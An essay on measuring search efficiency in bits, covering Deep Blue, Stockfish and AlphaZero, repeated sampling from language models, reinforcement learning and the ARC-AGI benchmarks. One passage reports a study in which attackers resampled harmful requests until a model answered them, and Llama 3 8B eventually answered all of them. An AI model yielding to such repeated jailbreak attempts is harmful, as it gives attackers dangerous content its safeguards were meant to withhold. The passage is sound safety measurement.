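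In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) agreed that Deep Blue was not really intelligent, but only because it was so narrow. It could not pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. He rejected the argument that blind search cannot be intelligent, because any explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not intelligent themselves, such as the operations of single neurons. If a grandmaster's skill came from comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier, he argued, a computer that did the same would look just as mechanical as Deep Blue.

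McDermott's argument is sound, but it doesn't count against subtracting a baseline, which depends on how many steps a method needs, not on how mechanical they look. Deep Blue's search was also far from blind, since it used knowledge about where good answers lie. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible chess positions at 10⁴⁷. Searching them all at 200 million a second would have taken Deep Blue about 1.6 × 10³¹ years. Instead it followed each line for a limited number of moves and then estimated who was winning, using rules that strong players had helped write.

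According to VentureBeat, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told reporters that a grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 positions per decision. *AlphaZero*, a 2018 summary for general readers by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, puts the figure at hundreds for a grandmaster, tens of thousands for AlphaZero and tens of millions for conventional engines. By this count the grandmaster is the most efficient of the three, though also the weakest player. In 1997, McDermott responded to the claim that grandmasters do not examine millions of sequences by asking, "How do you know?" Players can report only the positions they are aware of, which may be a small part of what their brains process.

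Position counts are more informative when the two programs being compared are similar in strength. In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, a series of more than 110,000 games, Stockfish needed to search fewer than 100,000 positions per move to play as well as a top human. Deep Blue searched 2,000 times as many every second, so the difference would be 11 bits even if it had moved after one second. Better software also reduced the total computing power needed. Thompson and colleagues cite a study that found a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer.

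### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero starts with only the rules of chess and learns by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. During a game, AlphaZero builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. At each branch it favours moves that have a high probability from the network, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not yet explored much. Most of the search therefore goes into a few promising lines.

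DeepMind published results from two matches between AlphaZero and Stockfish 8, a version of the engine that had won the 2016 computer championship. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported the first. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), published in *Science*, reported the second. AlphaZero ran on tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, while Stockfish ran on ordinary processors.

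| | First match (2017) | Second match (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads | 44 processor cores |
| AlphaZero's positions per second | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Stockfish's positions per second | 70 million | 60 million |
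| Ratio in bits | 9.8 | 10.0 |

In *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero*, the chess writer Albert Silver (2018) recounts that critics complained after the first match that AlphaZero had used a "supercomputer" and that the conditions had crippled Stockfish. For the second match, DeepMind gave Stockfish far more thinking time, 32 gigabytes of memory for storing positions, and tables of solved endgames. AlphaZero still won. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong book of prepared openings.

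The ten-bit figure understates AlphaZero's saving in positions, because AlphaZero searched less and was also the stronger player. A clean comparison of effort needs two players with equal results, and DeepMind came close to this by reducing AlphaZero's thinking time. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the time, and *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reports that Stockfish began to outscore it only when the time odds reached 30 to 1. The two were therefore equally strong when AlphaZero searched between a 10,000th and a 30,000th as many positions as Stockfish, a saving of 13.3 to 14.9 bits.

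### Why Stockfish is not a brute-force search

Stockfish relies on alpha–beta pruning, which skips positions that cannot affect the choice of move. Suppose White is comparing two moves. Black's best reply to the first leaves White slightly ahead. While examining the second, the engine finds a reply that wins White's queen for nothing. It can reject the second move without examining Black's other replies, because they cannot make that move better for White.

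A typical position has about 35 legal moves. Looking ten half-moves ahead, five by each player, therefore leads to 35¹⁰ final positions, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵. Alpha–beta can reach the same answer in two parts:

1. To prove that White can get at least a certain result, the engine needs one good move at each of White's five turns, but it must check all 35 replies at each of Black's. That makes 35⁵ final positions.
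2. To prove that White can get no more than that, it needs one good reply at each of Black's turns, but it must check all 35 of White's moves each time. That makes another 35⁵.

Only one position belongs to both parts, so the total is

2 × 35⁵ − 1 = 105,043,749

At 60 million positions a second, alpha–beta at its best takes less than two seconds, compared with about 18 months for the full search, a saving of 24.6 bits. Like Grover's algorithm, it reduces the work to roughly its square root, so an engine can look about twice as far ahead with the same effort.

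These figures assume that the engine always examines the best move first, and alpha–beta would save nothing if it always examined the worst move first. Much of an engine's skill therefore lies in guessing which moves are good before searching them properly. According to Silver and colleagues, Stockfish guessed by running a shallow search to choose the order for a deeper one, giving priority to promising captures, and trying moves that had worked well elsewhere in the search. It also stored its results in case the same position arose by another route.

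Stockfish also took riskier shortcuts. It searched less deeply after moves that looked unpromising, and it abandoned a line if a player would still be doing well there after passing a turn. These rules can discard the right move, so they rely on knowledge of chess in a way that alpha–beta does not.

AlphaZero's lead of ten bits or more is thus over a program that was itself far above blind search. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes many older engines as playing by "brute force", a common phrase in chess for relying on a very large number of evaluations. It does not mean searching without information.

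### What each position costs

AlphaZero does far more arithmetic on each position than Stockfish 8 did. According to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the main body of its network has 19 blocks with two layers each, or 38 layers. McGrath and colleagues give the size of a layer. It computes 256 numbers for each of the board's 64 squares, and each number depends on 256 numbers from each square in a 3 × 3 neighbourhood. The multiplications in one layer come to

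64 × 256 × 9 × 256 ≈ 38 million

Each multiplication comes with an addition, so 38 layers take about 2.9 billion operations, or roughly three billion with the input and output layers.

The hardware figures support this estimate. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports a peak speed of 92 trillion operations a second for a first-generation TPU. Four of them could do 368 trillion, or about six billion for each of the 60,000 positions AlphaZero searched per second. The network would need half of those six billion operations.

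Stockfish's 44 cores each ran at 2.2 billion cycles a second, or about 1,600 cycles per position. This is only a rough guide to the amount of arithmetic, because a core can complete several operations in a cycle. If we count one operation per cycle, AlphaZero did nearly two million times as much arithmetic per position as Stockfish. It searched only a thousandth as many positions, so it did about 1,900 times as much arithmetic in total.

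We can also compare the machines' capacity. Jouppi and colleagues credit an 18-core Intel processor with 2.6 trillion operations a second at the same low precision. At that rate, 44 cores could do about 6.4 trillion, a fifty-eighth of the capacity of AlphaZero's chips. This comparison is more favorable to AlphaZero because it counts all of Stockfish's capacity, most of which Stockfish did not use.

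AlphaZero does better if we count electricity. In Jouppi and colleagues' tests, a busy server with four TPUs drew 384 watts, while one with two of the Intel processors drew 455.

| Measure of effort | AlphaZero's lead with equal time (bits) | AlphaZero's lead at equal strength (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Positions searched | 10.0 | 13.3 to 14.9 |
| Electricity | 0.2 | 3.6 to 5.2 |
| Thinking time | 0 | 3.3 to 4.9 |
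| Peak capacity of the hardware | −5.9 | −2.5 to −0.9 |
| Arithmetic, at one Stockfish operation per cycle | −10.9 | −7.5 to −6.0 |

AlphaZero's advantage in positions searched disappears when the measure is arithmetic operations. The advantage is about a third as large in time, and probably in electricity. The electricity figure is less certain because AlphaZero's match machine also had 44 processor cores, which may have drawn more power than the test server's.

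Much of the remaining difference comes from the chips. On Stockfish's processors, AlphaZero would have searched at most about 1,000 positions a second. This is equivalent to cutting AlphaZero's time to a fifty-eighth, and Stockfish was already winning when AlphaZero had a thirtieth of the time. Stockfish would therefore probably have won a match in which both engines used ordinary processors. But Silver and colleagues point out that Stockfish could not use TPUs, so AlphaZero deserves some credit for being able to run on faster hardware.

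None of these measures includes training, which used 5,000 TPUs for nine hours. The four TPUs in the match machine would take about 15 months to do the same amount of computing.

An experiment with a newer engine isolates the effect of computation per position. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained an AlphaZero-style engine on eight graphics processors in 2.5 days, then trained networks about a thirteenth of the size to imitate it. One of these needed 850 searches per move to match the original network at 64, so the larger network was 3.7 bits ahead in positions but level in arithmetic. In time, the larger network led by about 2.2 bits, because a search also involves work outside the network, and the small network could make only 186 searches while the large one made 64. With those numbers of searches, the small network was 166 rating points weaker.

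### Why a chess move has no simple baseline

The usual formula for bits above baseline gives absurd results in chess. If a position has 35 legal moves and one is best, finding it is worth log₂ 35, or 5.1 bits. Stockfish searches 3.6 billion positions in one minute, which sets the brute-force baseline at 31.7 bits. Subtracting the baseline gives Stockfish a score of about −27 bits, and the same calculation gives AlphaZero about −17. Taken literally, these scores mean that a blind search would have done better than either engine.

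No tester exists that can report whether a chess move is best. If an engine had one, it could try all 35 moves and be done. An engine's evaluation is an estimate of how good one future position is, and certifying a move would mean working out the rest of the game. Searching a position therefore doesn't test a candidate move, and the rule that each doubling adds one bit doesn't apply. The ten-bit gap between the engines still holds only because the reference search cancels when we compare them.

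Exhaustive look-ahead is a more natural zero point for chess. Alpha–beta improves on it by up to 24.6 bits at a depth of ten half-moves and would improve on it by up to 50.3 bits at 20, so the advantage depends on the depth even though the method is the same.

Another possibility is to treat a complete strategy, a list of one move for each of the 10⁴⁷ positions, as the candidate. Specifying one such strategy takes about 5 × 10⁴⁷ bits. In principle, an engine's optimization power would depend on the share of these strategies that play at least as well as the engine. Nobody can estimate that share, so chess programmers measure playing strength instead.

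### What Elo gains per doubling show

An Elo rating summarizes a player's results against other players. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, and 120 points to odds of two to one. Unlike optimization power, Elo ratings do not measure how rare good play is among all possible ways of playing.

Many people have measured how many rating points an engine gains when it searches twice as many positions. Thompson and colleagues compared programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times the computing power went with 242 more points, or 73 per doubling. Deep Blue's designers had expected 200 points for each tenfold increase, or 60 per doubling.

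An older experiment gives a similar figure. Ken Thompson found that his chess machine Belle gained about 200 points for each extra half-move it looked ahead, according to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012). With ideal alpha–beta pruning, an extra half-move multiplies the work by about √35, or 5.9, so this is about 78 points per doubling of the work.

The gain varies widely between engines and search budgets. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a formula from Stockfish's developers that implies 99 points per doubling. In the forum post *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*, Uri Blass drew attention to results in which Stockfish gained very little at first and then far more. Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480 [Leela's Limit Reached]*, tested a network of about AlphaZero's size on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled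 on AlphaZero, and found almost no gain beyond 400,000 positions per move. Braun's engine shows the decline within a single program.

| Engine | Positions or searches per move | Elo gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 100 to 200 | 40 |
| Stockfish | 3,125 to 6,250 | 286 |
| Braun's engine | 100 to 1,000 | 141 |
| Braun's engine | 1,000 to 10,000 | 57 |
| Braun's engine | 10,000 to 100,000 | 41 |
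| Leela Chess Zero (2018) | Above 400,000 | 1 to 7 |

The gain per doubling measures how much stronger an engine would become if it searched twice as much as it does now, not how much of its strength comes from search. As with Jones's Hex networks, a program that picks among excellent plans could gain as much from doubling its search as one that picks among poor ones. A small gain also does not prove that an engine searches badly, since the engine may already choose the right move most of the time.

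Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in strength to computing power. Another problem with this figure is that newer programs had better algorithms as well as faster machines, and a comparison across decades cannot easily separate the two. They cite a study in which modern software reached Kasparov's level on a 1994 computer, which suggests that algorithms mattered a great deal.

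Draws also distort the scale. AlphaZero scored 57% in the second match, a lead of only 52 rating points. Without the draws, its 26 wins for each loss would give a lead of 565 points. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the ratings in chess compared with other games, and that many people believe perfect play leads to a draw. If it does, two perfect players would have equal ratings even if one searched a million times as much as the other.

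Converting a rating gap into doublings of effort is unreliable. By the Stockfish developers' formula, a 52-point lead is worth about half a doubling of speed, but in the time-handicap games DeepMind had to halve AlphaZero's time three to five times before the lead disappeared.

Chess ratings are also used in the debate about how fast AI could improve. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the argument that an AI improving itself would soon stall, because most tasks need exponentially more computing power to keep performance rising steadily. Each doubling of computing power adds 73 points to a chess player's rating, which seems to fit this argument, but ratings are logarithmic, so each doubling also multiplies the player's odds by about 1.5.

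### Engines since 2020

In 2017, Silver and colleagues wrote that engines combining alpha–beta search with neural networks had failed to compete with faster handwritten evaluations. That changed in 2020, when Stockfish adopted NNUE, a neural network small enough to run on ordinary processors. NNUE saves work by updating only the calculations that a move affects. *Estimating Idea Production* records an abrupt jump in Stockfish's efficiency at that point. By 2023, the developers had removed the handwritten evaluation, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

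Leela Chess Zero kept AlphaZero's approach of searching few positions with a large network. Its networks vary so much in size that the computation per position differs widely even within this project. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) lists typical designs from 10 blocks with 128 filters to 24 blocks with 320. Arithmetic per position grows with the number of blocks and the square of the number of filters, so the largest of these networks does about 15 times as much as the smallest.

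Some networks now play well without any look-ahead. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained one, a transformer (the type of network behind large language models), on Stockfish's evaluations of positions from ten million games. It reached grandmaster level in fast online games. It would appear very efficient if measured by positions searched, but Stockfish did a very large amount of search to produce its training data.

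Braun's matches show how the saving in positions changes with the search budget. Braun's engine played Stockfish 13, which already had a neural network, with each side limited to a fixed amount of search. The two engines were close to equal in the following pairings.

| Braun's engine: searches per move | Stockfish 13: positions per move | Braun's engine's score | Saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
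| None (network's first choice) | 1,000 | 44% | 10.0 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 48% | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 45% | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 52% | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 53% | 1.0 |

The first row counts the network's single evaluation of the board as one position. The difference in search efficiency in that row matches the ten bits from AlphaZero's games, but it almost disappears by the last row. Part of the decline may come from the engine examining several positions at once in its longest searches, which can make each one less useful. Even so, the difference in search efficiency between two engines evidently varies with the search budget.

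Stockfish, which uses alpha–beta search and a small network, is again the leading engine. Stockfish's developers (2026) released version 19 in September and reported that it consistently takes first place in engine championships. It gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18 and won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost. They trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had evaluated. Stockfish's quick evaluations during a game therefore draw on slow evaluations by a much larger network, and a count of positions per second leaves out that earlier work.

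## Repeated sampling and puzzle tests for AI systems

A user can put the same question to a language model a thousand times, starting afresh each time, and keep any answer that passes a test. No attempt uses the results of earlier ones, so this is blind search in its simplest form. However, much of the computation behind each answer took place earlier, during the model's training, as with Stockfish's network.

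### From one problem to a whole test

Researchers measure repeated sampling with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This is the formula for a blind search with a fixed budget, so while success is unlikely, each doubling of k almost doubles the chance of success, a gain of almost one bit.

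In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured this across whole tests. They generated up to 10,000 answers per problem and calculated the average pass@k, which they called coverage.

| Model and test | Coverage with one try | Coverage with many tries | Doublings of effort | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 tries) | 13.3 | 8.5 |
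| Pythia-160M, mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 tries) | 13.3 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, software repairs | 15.9% | 56% (250 tries) | 8.0 | 1.8 |

These models are weak by 2026 standards, but the slow growth still needs explaining. If Gemma-2B had a 0.02% chance of solving any given programming problem on each try, it would have solved 86% of them in 10,000 tries instead of 7.1%.

The explanation is that problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the success rates for the problems on a test are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The average success rate is 50% for one try, and the expected share of problems still unsolved after k tries is 1/(k + 1), or 9% after ten tries. If every problem had a 50% success rate, only 0.1% would remain unsolved after ten tries. Repeated sampling soon solves the easy problems, and the share still unsolved then depends on the very hard ones.

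Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) generalized this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. If the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near p = 0, the unsolved share falls in proportion to 1/k^b for large k. An even spread of success rates has b = 1, so each doubling of k halves the unsolved share. With b = 0.5, each doubling cuts it by only 29%.

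They checked the rule on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that attackers had repeatedly tried to get AI models to answer. The formula for a single problem held for both sets, and the averages usually followed the slower curve. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which answered every harmful request within the allowed number of attempts. Because it had no group of very hard cases to slow the average, attackers' average success rose faster than the rule for the other models predicts.

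A flattening coverage curve is therefore poor evidence that sampling has stopped working on any particular problem. It may reflect only the mix of problems the examiner chose.

Brown and colleagues also noticed that, for models of the same family, the coverage curves have nearly the same shape when plotted against the logarithm of the number of tries, but are shifted sideways from one another. If the shift is four doublings, the weaker model needs 16 times as many tries to reach any given coverage. The stronger model's lead is then four bits however many tries are allowed, and it can be measured without a zero point.

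### A zero point inside a trained model

Repeated sampling from a language model is blind only relative to what the model learned in training. Suppose a correct program has 300 characters. At eight bits per character, a random typist could produce 2^2,400 different texts of that length. Even if 2^1,000 of them were correct programs, each attempt would have a 1 in 2^1,400 chance of success, a target of 1,400 bits. A problem that Gemma-2B solves at its average rate of 0.02% per attempt is a target of only 12.3 bits. The model therefore accounts for nearly 1,388 of the 1,400 bits, and repeated sampling has to supply the other 12.3.

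A single correct program from a weak model scores over a thousand bits above the baseline of a random typist. If the baseline is instead the model's own sampling, 10,000 tries score about zero, no matter how many more problems they solve. This second baseline is more useful for judging a search method built on top of a model, because it shows whether the method does better than sampling the model repeatedly.

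It also changes the interpretation of one of Brown and colleagues' main results. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the software problems in one try and 56% in 250 tries, while the best system at the time solved 43% in one try. DeepSeek is ahead on coverage, but its extra tries amount to about eight doublings of effort.

Measuring effort in dollars instead of tries can reverse the comparison again. With the same supporting software, five tries per problem with DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total, while one try per problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. DeepSeek used 2.3 bits more effort than Claude in tries but 2.2 bits less in dollars.

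The model's knowledge also limits what sampling can find in practice. Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models on the programming contests, and none solved any problem in 10,000 tries. They suspected the models had seen too little code in training.

### The cost of checking answers

Pass@k assumes that right answers can be recognized. A proof checker or a set of software tests can do this, but many questions have no such check. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered mathematics problems, the share with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% with 100 tries to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick out the right answers by majority vote or with a model trained to score them. Over the same range, the biggest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%, so these methods missed almost all the additional right answers.

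Even a reliable tester may be expensive. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, count both expenses:

total cost = (cost of generating and scoring an answer × answers generated) + (cost of a check × checks made)

Suppose generating an answer and giving it a rough score costs one cent, and a reliable check costs ten cents. A tenth of the answers get a high score, and a fifth of those are right. Among the other answers, one in 1,000 is right. Finding a right answer costs $5.26 on average if every answer is checked, and $1.00 if only the high scorers are.

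Dughmi and colleagues prove that the cheapest policy checks an answer if its chance of being right exceeds the price of a check divided by the expected cost of solving the problem from scratch. In the example, that threshold is 10 cents divided by $1.00, or 10%. High-scoring answers have a 20% chance of being right, so they are worth checking.

The selective policy saves 2.4 bits if we measure effort in money and 3.3 bits if we count only checks. It saves nothing if we count only generated answers, because it discards a few correct ones and so has to generate slightly more.

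In practice, nobody knows these probabilities in advance. Dughmi and colleagues' program starts with a small batch, checks the answers with the highest scores, and keeps increasing the amount of computation until one passes. They prove that it uses at most 154 times the ideal amount of computation on average. That guarantee is loose, allowing a loss of 7.3 bits, but in experiments the program cut average computation by a factor of 2.9 on mathematics problems and 5.5 on programming problems, compared with the least computationally demanding fixed plan that always succeeded. These savings of 1.5 and 2.5 bits cover only problems for which the model had produced at least one right answer.

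### Does reinforcement learning add ability or save samples?

Repeated sampling also let researchers test what training adds to a model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This method produced large gains in mathematics and programming, and many researchers believed it was teaching models new ways to reason.

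Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this belief in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many tries before and after such training. Their mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Both versions of each model received the same prompts, without worked examples. Other experiments covered programming and questions about images.

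The trained models did better with one try, but the original models, known as base models, caught up and overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On a mathematics test called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. In a separate training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one try but fell with 256 tries.

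A test with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves the first problem in 10% of tries and the second in 1%. After training, it solves the first in 80% of tries and never solves the second.

| Tries per problem | Base model's coverage | Trained model's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 19.2% | 49.9% |
| 16 | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| 32 | 62.0% | 50.0% |
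| 128 | 86.2% | 50.0% |

A base model might guess some answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. At least one attempt contained valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every software test.

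Yue and colleagues also found that the base models were already fairly likely to produce the kind of reasoning that the trained models used. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger one, improved coverage at every number of tries. They concluded that current reinforcement learning helps models find right answers in fewer tries but doesn't give them fundamentally new ways to reason.

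The experiments support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If its true success rate is one in 1,000, it will fail all 256 tries 77% of the time. Yue and colleagues concede that even choosing words at random would eventually produce any correct solution. Whether an ability counts as "already in" the base model therefore depends on how many tries researchers allow, and they choose limits such as 128 or 1,024 for practical reasons.

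If we subtract a baseline, needing fewer samples counts as an ability. In the two-problem example, training makes success on the first problem eight times as likely per try, which is worth three bits. The locksmith who listened to the tumblers earned credit in the same way. On the second problem, training leaves the model unable to find the solution, however many tries it gets. Bits above baseline would favour the trained model on problems that both versions can solve, and the base model on problems that only the base model can solve. An average over the test could hide either effect.

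Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change the result. When they increased the number of answers per problem during training from 8 to 32, coverage improved slightly, but the base model still did better at large k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, by contrast, that reinforcement learning with a curriculum, a planned order of training problems, can take a model beyond its base.

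The order could matter because training can reinforce a right answer only if the model produces one. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, it has a 0.8% chance of producing at least one right answer in eight tries. If practice on easier problems first raises its success rate to 10%, that chance rises to 57%. A long training run could therefore build up in steps an ability that direct sampling from the base model would almost never show.

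The 2025 experiments also used small models, and trained models have since advanced. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described its model GPT-5.6 Sol as having solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Measuring how much reinforcement learning contributed to that result would require giving the base model the same problem and a comparable budget.

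### Program search on the first ARC puzzles

Some test designers have tried to make repeated guessing useless. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a particular task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Subtracting a brute-force baseline withholds credit for what search could have achieved, and Chollet's approach extends this to what knowledge and experience could have achieved.

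The paper came with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing old answers doesn't help.

A ten-by-ten grid with ten possible colours has 10¹⁰⁰ possible fillings, so the right one is a 332-bit target and guessing it directly is hopeless. A computer can search through rules instead. It combines simple operations, such as rotating a shape or filling a hole, into short programs and tests each one on the example pairs. If a program reproduces every example, the computer applies it to the new grid.

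*ARC-AGI-3* reports that the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search over a library of handmade operations. This approach dominated the field for the next three years.

How far such a program scores above baseline depends on which search we use as the baseline. Suppose the library has 100 operations and a puzzle needs three of them in the right order. There are a million three-step programs, so if one works, finding it takes about 20 bits of search. A program search that tests all million scores 312 bits above a baseline of guessing grids, but about zero above a baseline of blind search through the same programs. The 312 bits come from the people who wrote the library, and the reported 20% doesn't separate their contribution from the computer's.

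ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required solvers to apply several rules in succession and rely more on interpreting symbols. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the first version. Longer rules make blind program search far slower. At a million programs a second, trying every three-step program from a library of 100 operations takes one second, while trying every ten-step program takes about three million years.

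### From 24% to 91% in a year

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at 20 cents per puzzle. The entry used a four-billion-parameter neural network that kept training during the test.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger later reached 13.3% on the public puzzles with a program that uses no neural network. It evolves candidate rules, giving priority to those that describe the examples concisely, and costs $0.000035 per puzzle. The neural network has the higher reported score, though on different puzzles. The symbolic program is cheaper by a factor of about 5,700, or 12.5 bits.

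More computing might not close the gap in scores. A blind search with a library of 100 operations would extend its programs by fewer than two steps if it had 5,700 times as much computing. Case and Danger's search is not blind, so it might gain more. They also combined it with the 2025 winner and scored 31.5%, which suggests that the two methods solve partly different puzzles.

By December 2026, these scores looked low. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of commercial models, lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

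*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a newer form of program search, in which several language-model agents write programs for a puzzle and test them on the examples, and another agent then revises their solutions. The system scored 87.2% on the public leaderboard, using four graphics processors for twelve hours. The 2020 winner searched through combinations of operations, whereas these agents propose programs that already look plausible. Like repeated sampling, this search starts from a trained model.

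Frieder's system ran under fixed limits on hardware and time, so subtracting a baseline would not change its rank among competitors with the same limits. Commercial models have no common limit, so their scores are weaker evidence of efficiency.

Neither the scores nor bits above baseline deduct the effort spent in training. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions until little is left to work out during the test. As evidence, it quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3, which used ARC's numbering of the colours even though the prompt had not mentioned it.

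### Counting actions against people

The third test, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games. A player receives no instructions and has to discover both the controls and the goal. The score for each level compares h, the number of actions a typical successful person took, with a, the number the AI took:

level score = (h/a)²

The ratio h/a is capped at 1.15, so an AI gains little by beating people by a wide margin. Later levels carry more weight than early ones.

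The foundation also tested the games with random play. A random player must not win a level more than once in 10,000 attempts, although opening levels can be easier. In one game, a random player completes the first level once in 355 attempts.

We can use these figures to compare the reported score with bits above baseline. Suppose a person completes a level in 50 actions, and a random player who stops after 50 actions wins once in 10,000 attempts. The random player then needs 500,000 actions on average to win.

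| Actions used | Reported level score | Bits above blind play |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (the human figure) | 100% | 13.3 |
| 100 | 25% | 12.3 |
| 250 | 4% | 11.0 |

The two measures rank the players in the same order, but the gaps between them differ greatly. Measured in bits, an AI that needs five times as many actions as a person keeps most of the human advantage over random play. It scores only 4% on the foundation's scale, which squares the ratio of human to AI actions to penalize inefficient play. That scale shows well how close a system is to people, while bits above blind play would show that even a system with a poor score can be far better than guessing.

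When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, at a cost of about $19,000. In that run, the model could keep its private reasoning between moves and condense long histories. When it could keep only the notes it chose to write for itself, its best score was 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000.

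Differences in set-up can reverse a ranking. In November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Faisal reports 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Fable 5.2 under the standard set-up. A zero point based on blind play would not show which model is better, because the set-up changes how many actions each model needs.

The choice of which resource to measure matters even more. With its reasoning preserved and its effort set to the maximum, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human figure on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Its run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game before bonuses and estimated that the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain activity would cost $0.00067.

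| Resource | Person | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's lead (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per level | 1 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| Payment per game | $12.78 | $315 | −4.6 |
| Brain energy against the model's price | $0.00067 | $315 | −18.8 |

The comparison in the last row is uneven because the price of an AI model covers much more than electricity. Even so, Astra's reported score is level with people's or slightly higher, while a score based on money would put it well behind.

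Because the score does not count computation between actions, it penalizes brute force only when it is carried out through actions in the game. In a separate experiment with a programming tool, Astra wrote its own models of the games and searched them for solutions. For a maze with guards, it built programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. The test is meant to reward this kind of planning, but a low action count does not measure how much searching the planning required.

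Using human performance as the reference has limits too. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accepts that comparing actions can expose differences that a pass mark hides, but warns against defining good reasoning as human-like efficiency. The foundation also kept only ARC games that at least two of ten people could finish without having seen them before, so the test leaves out problems that people find hard and a machine might find easy.
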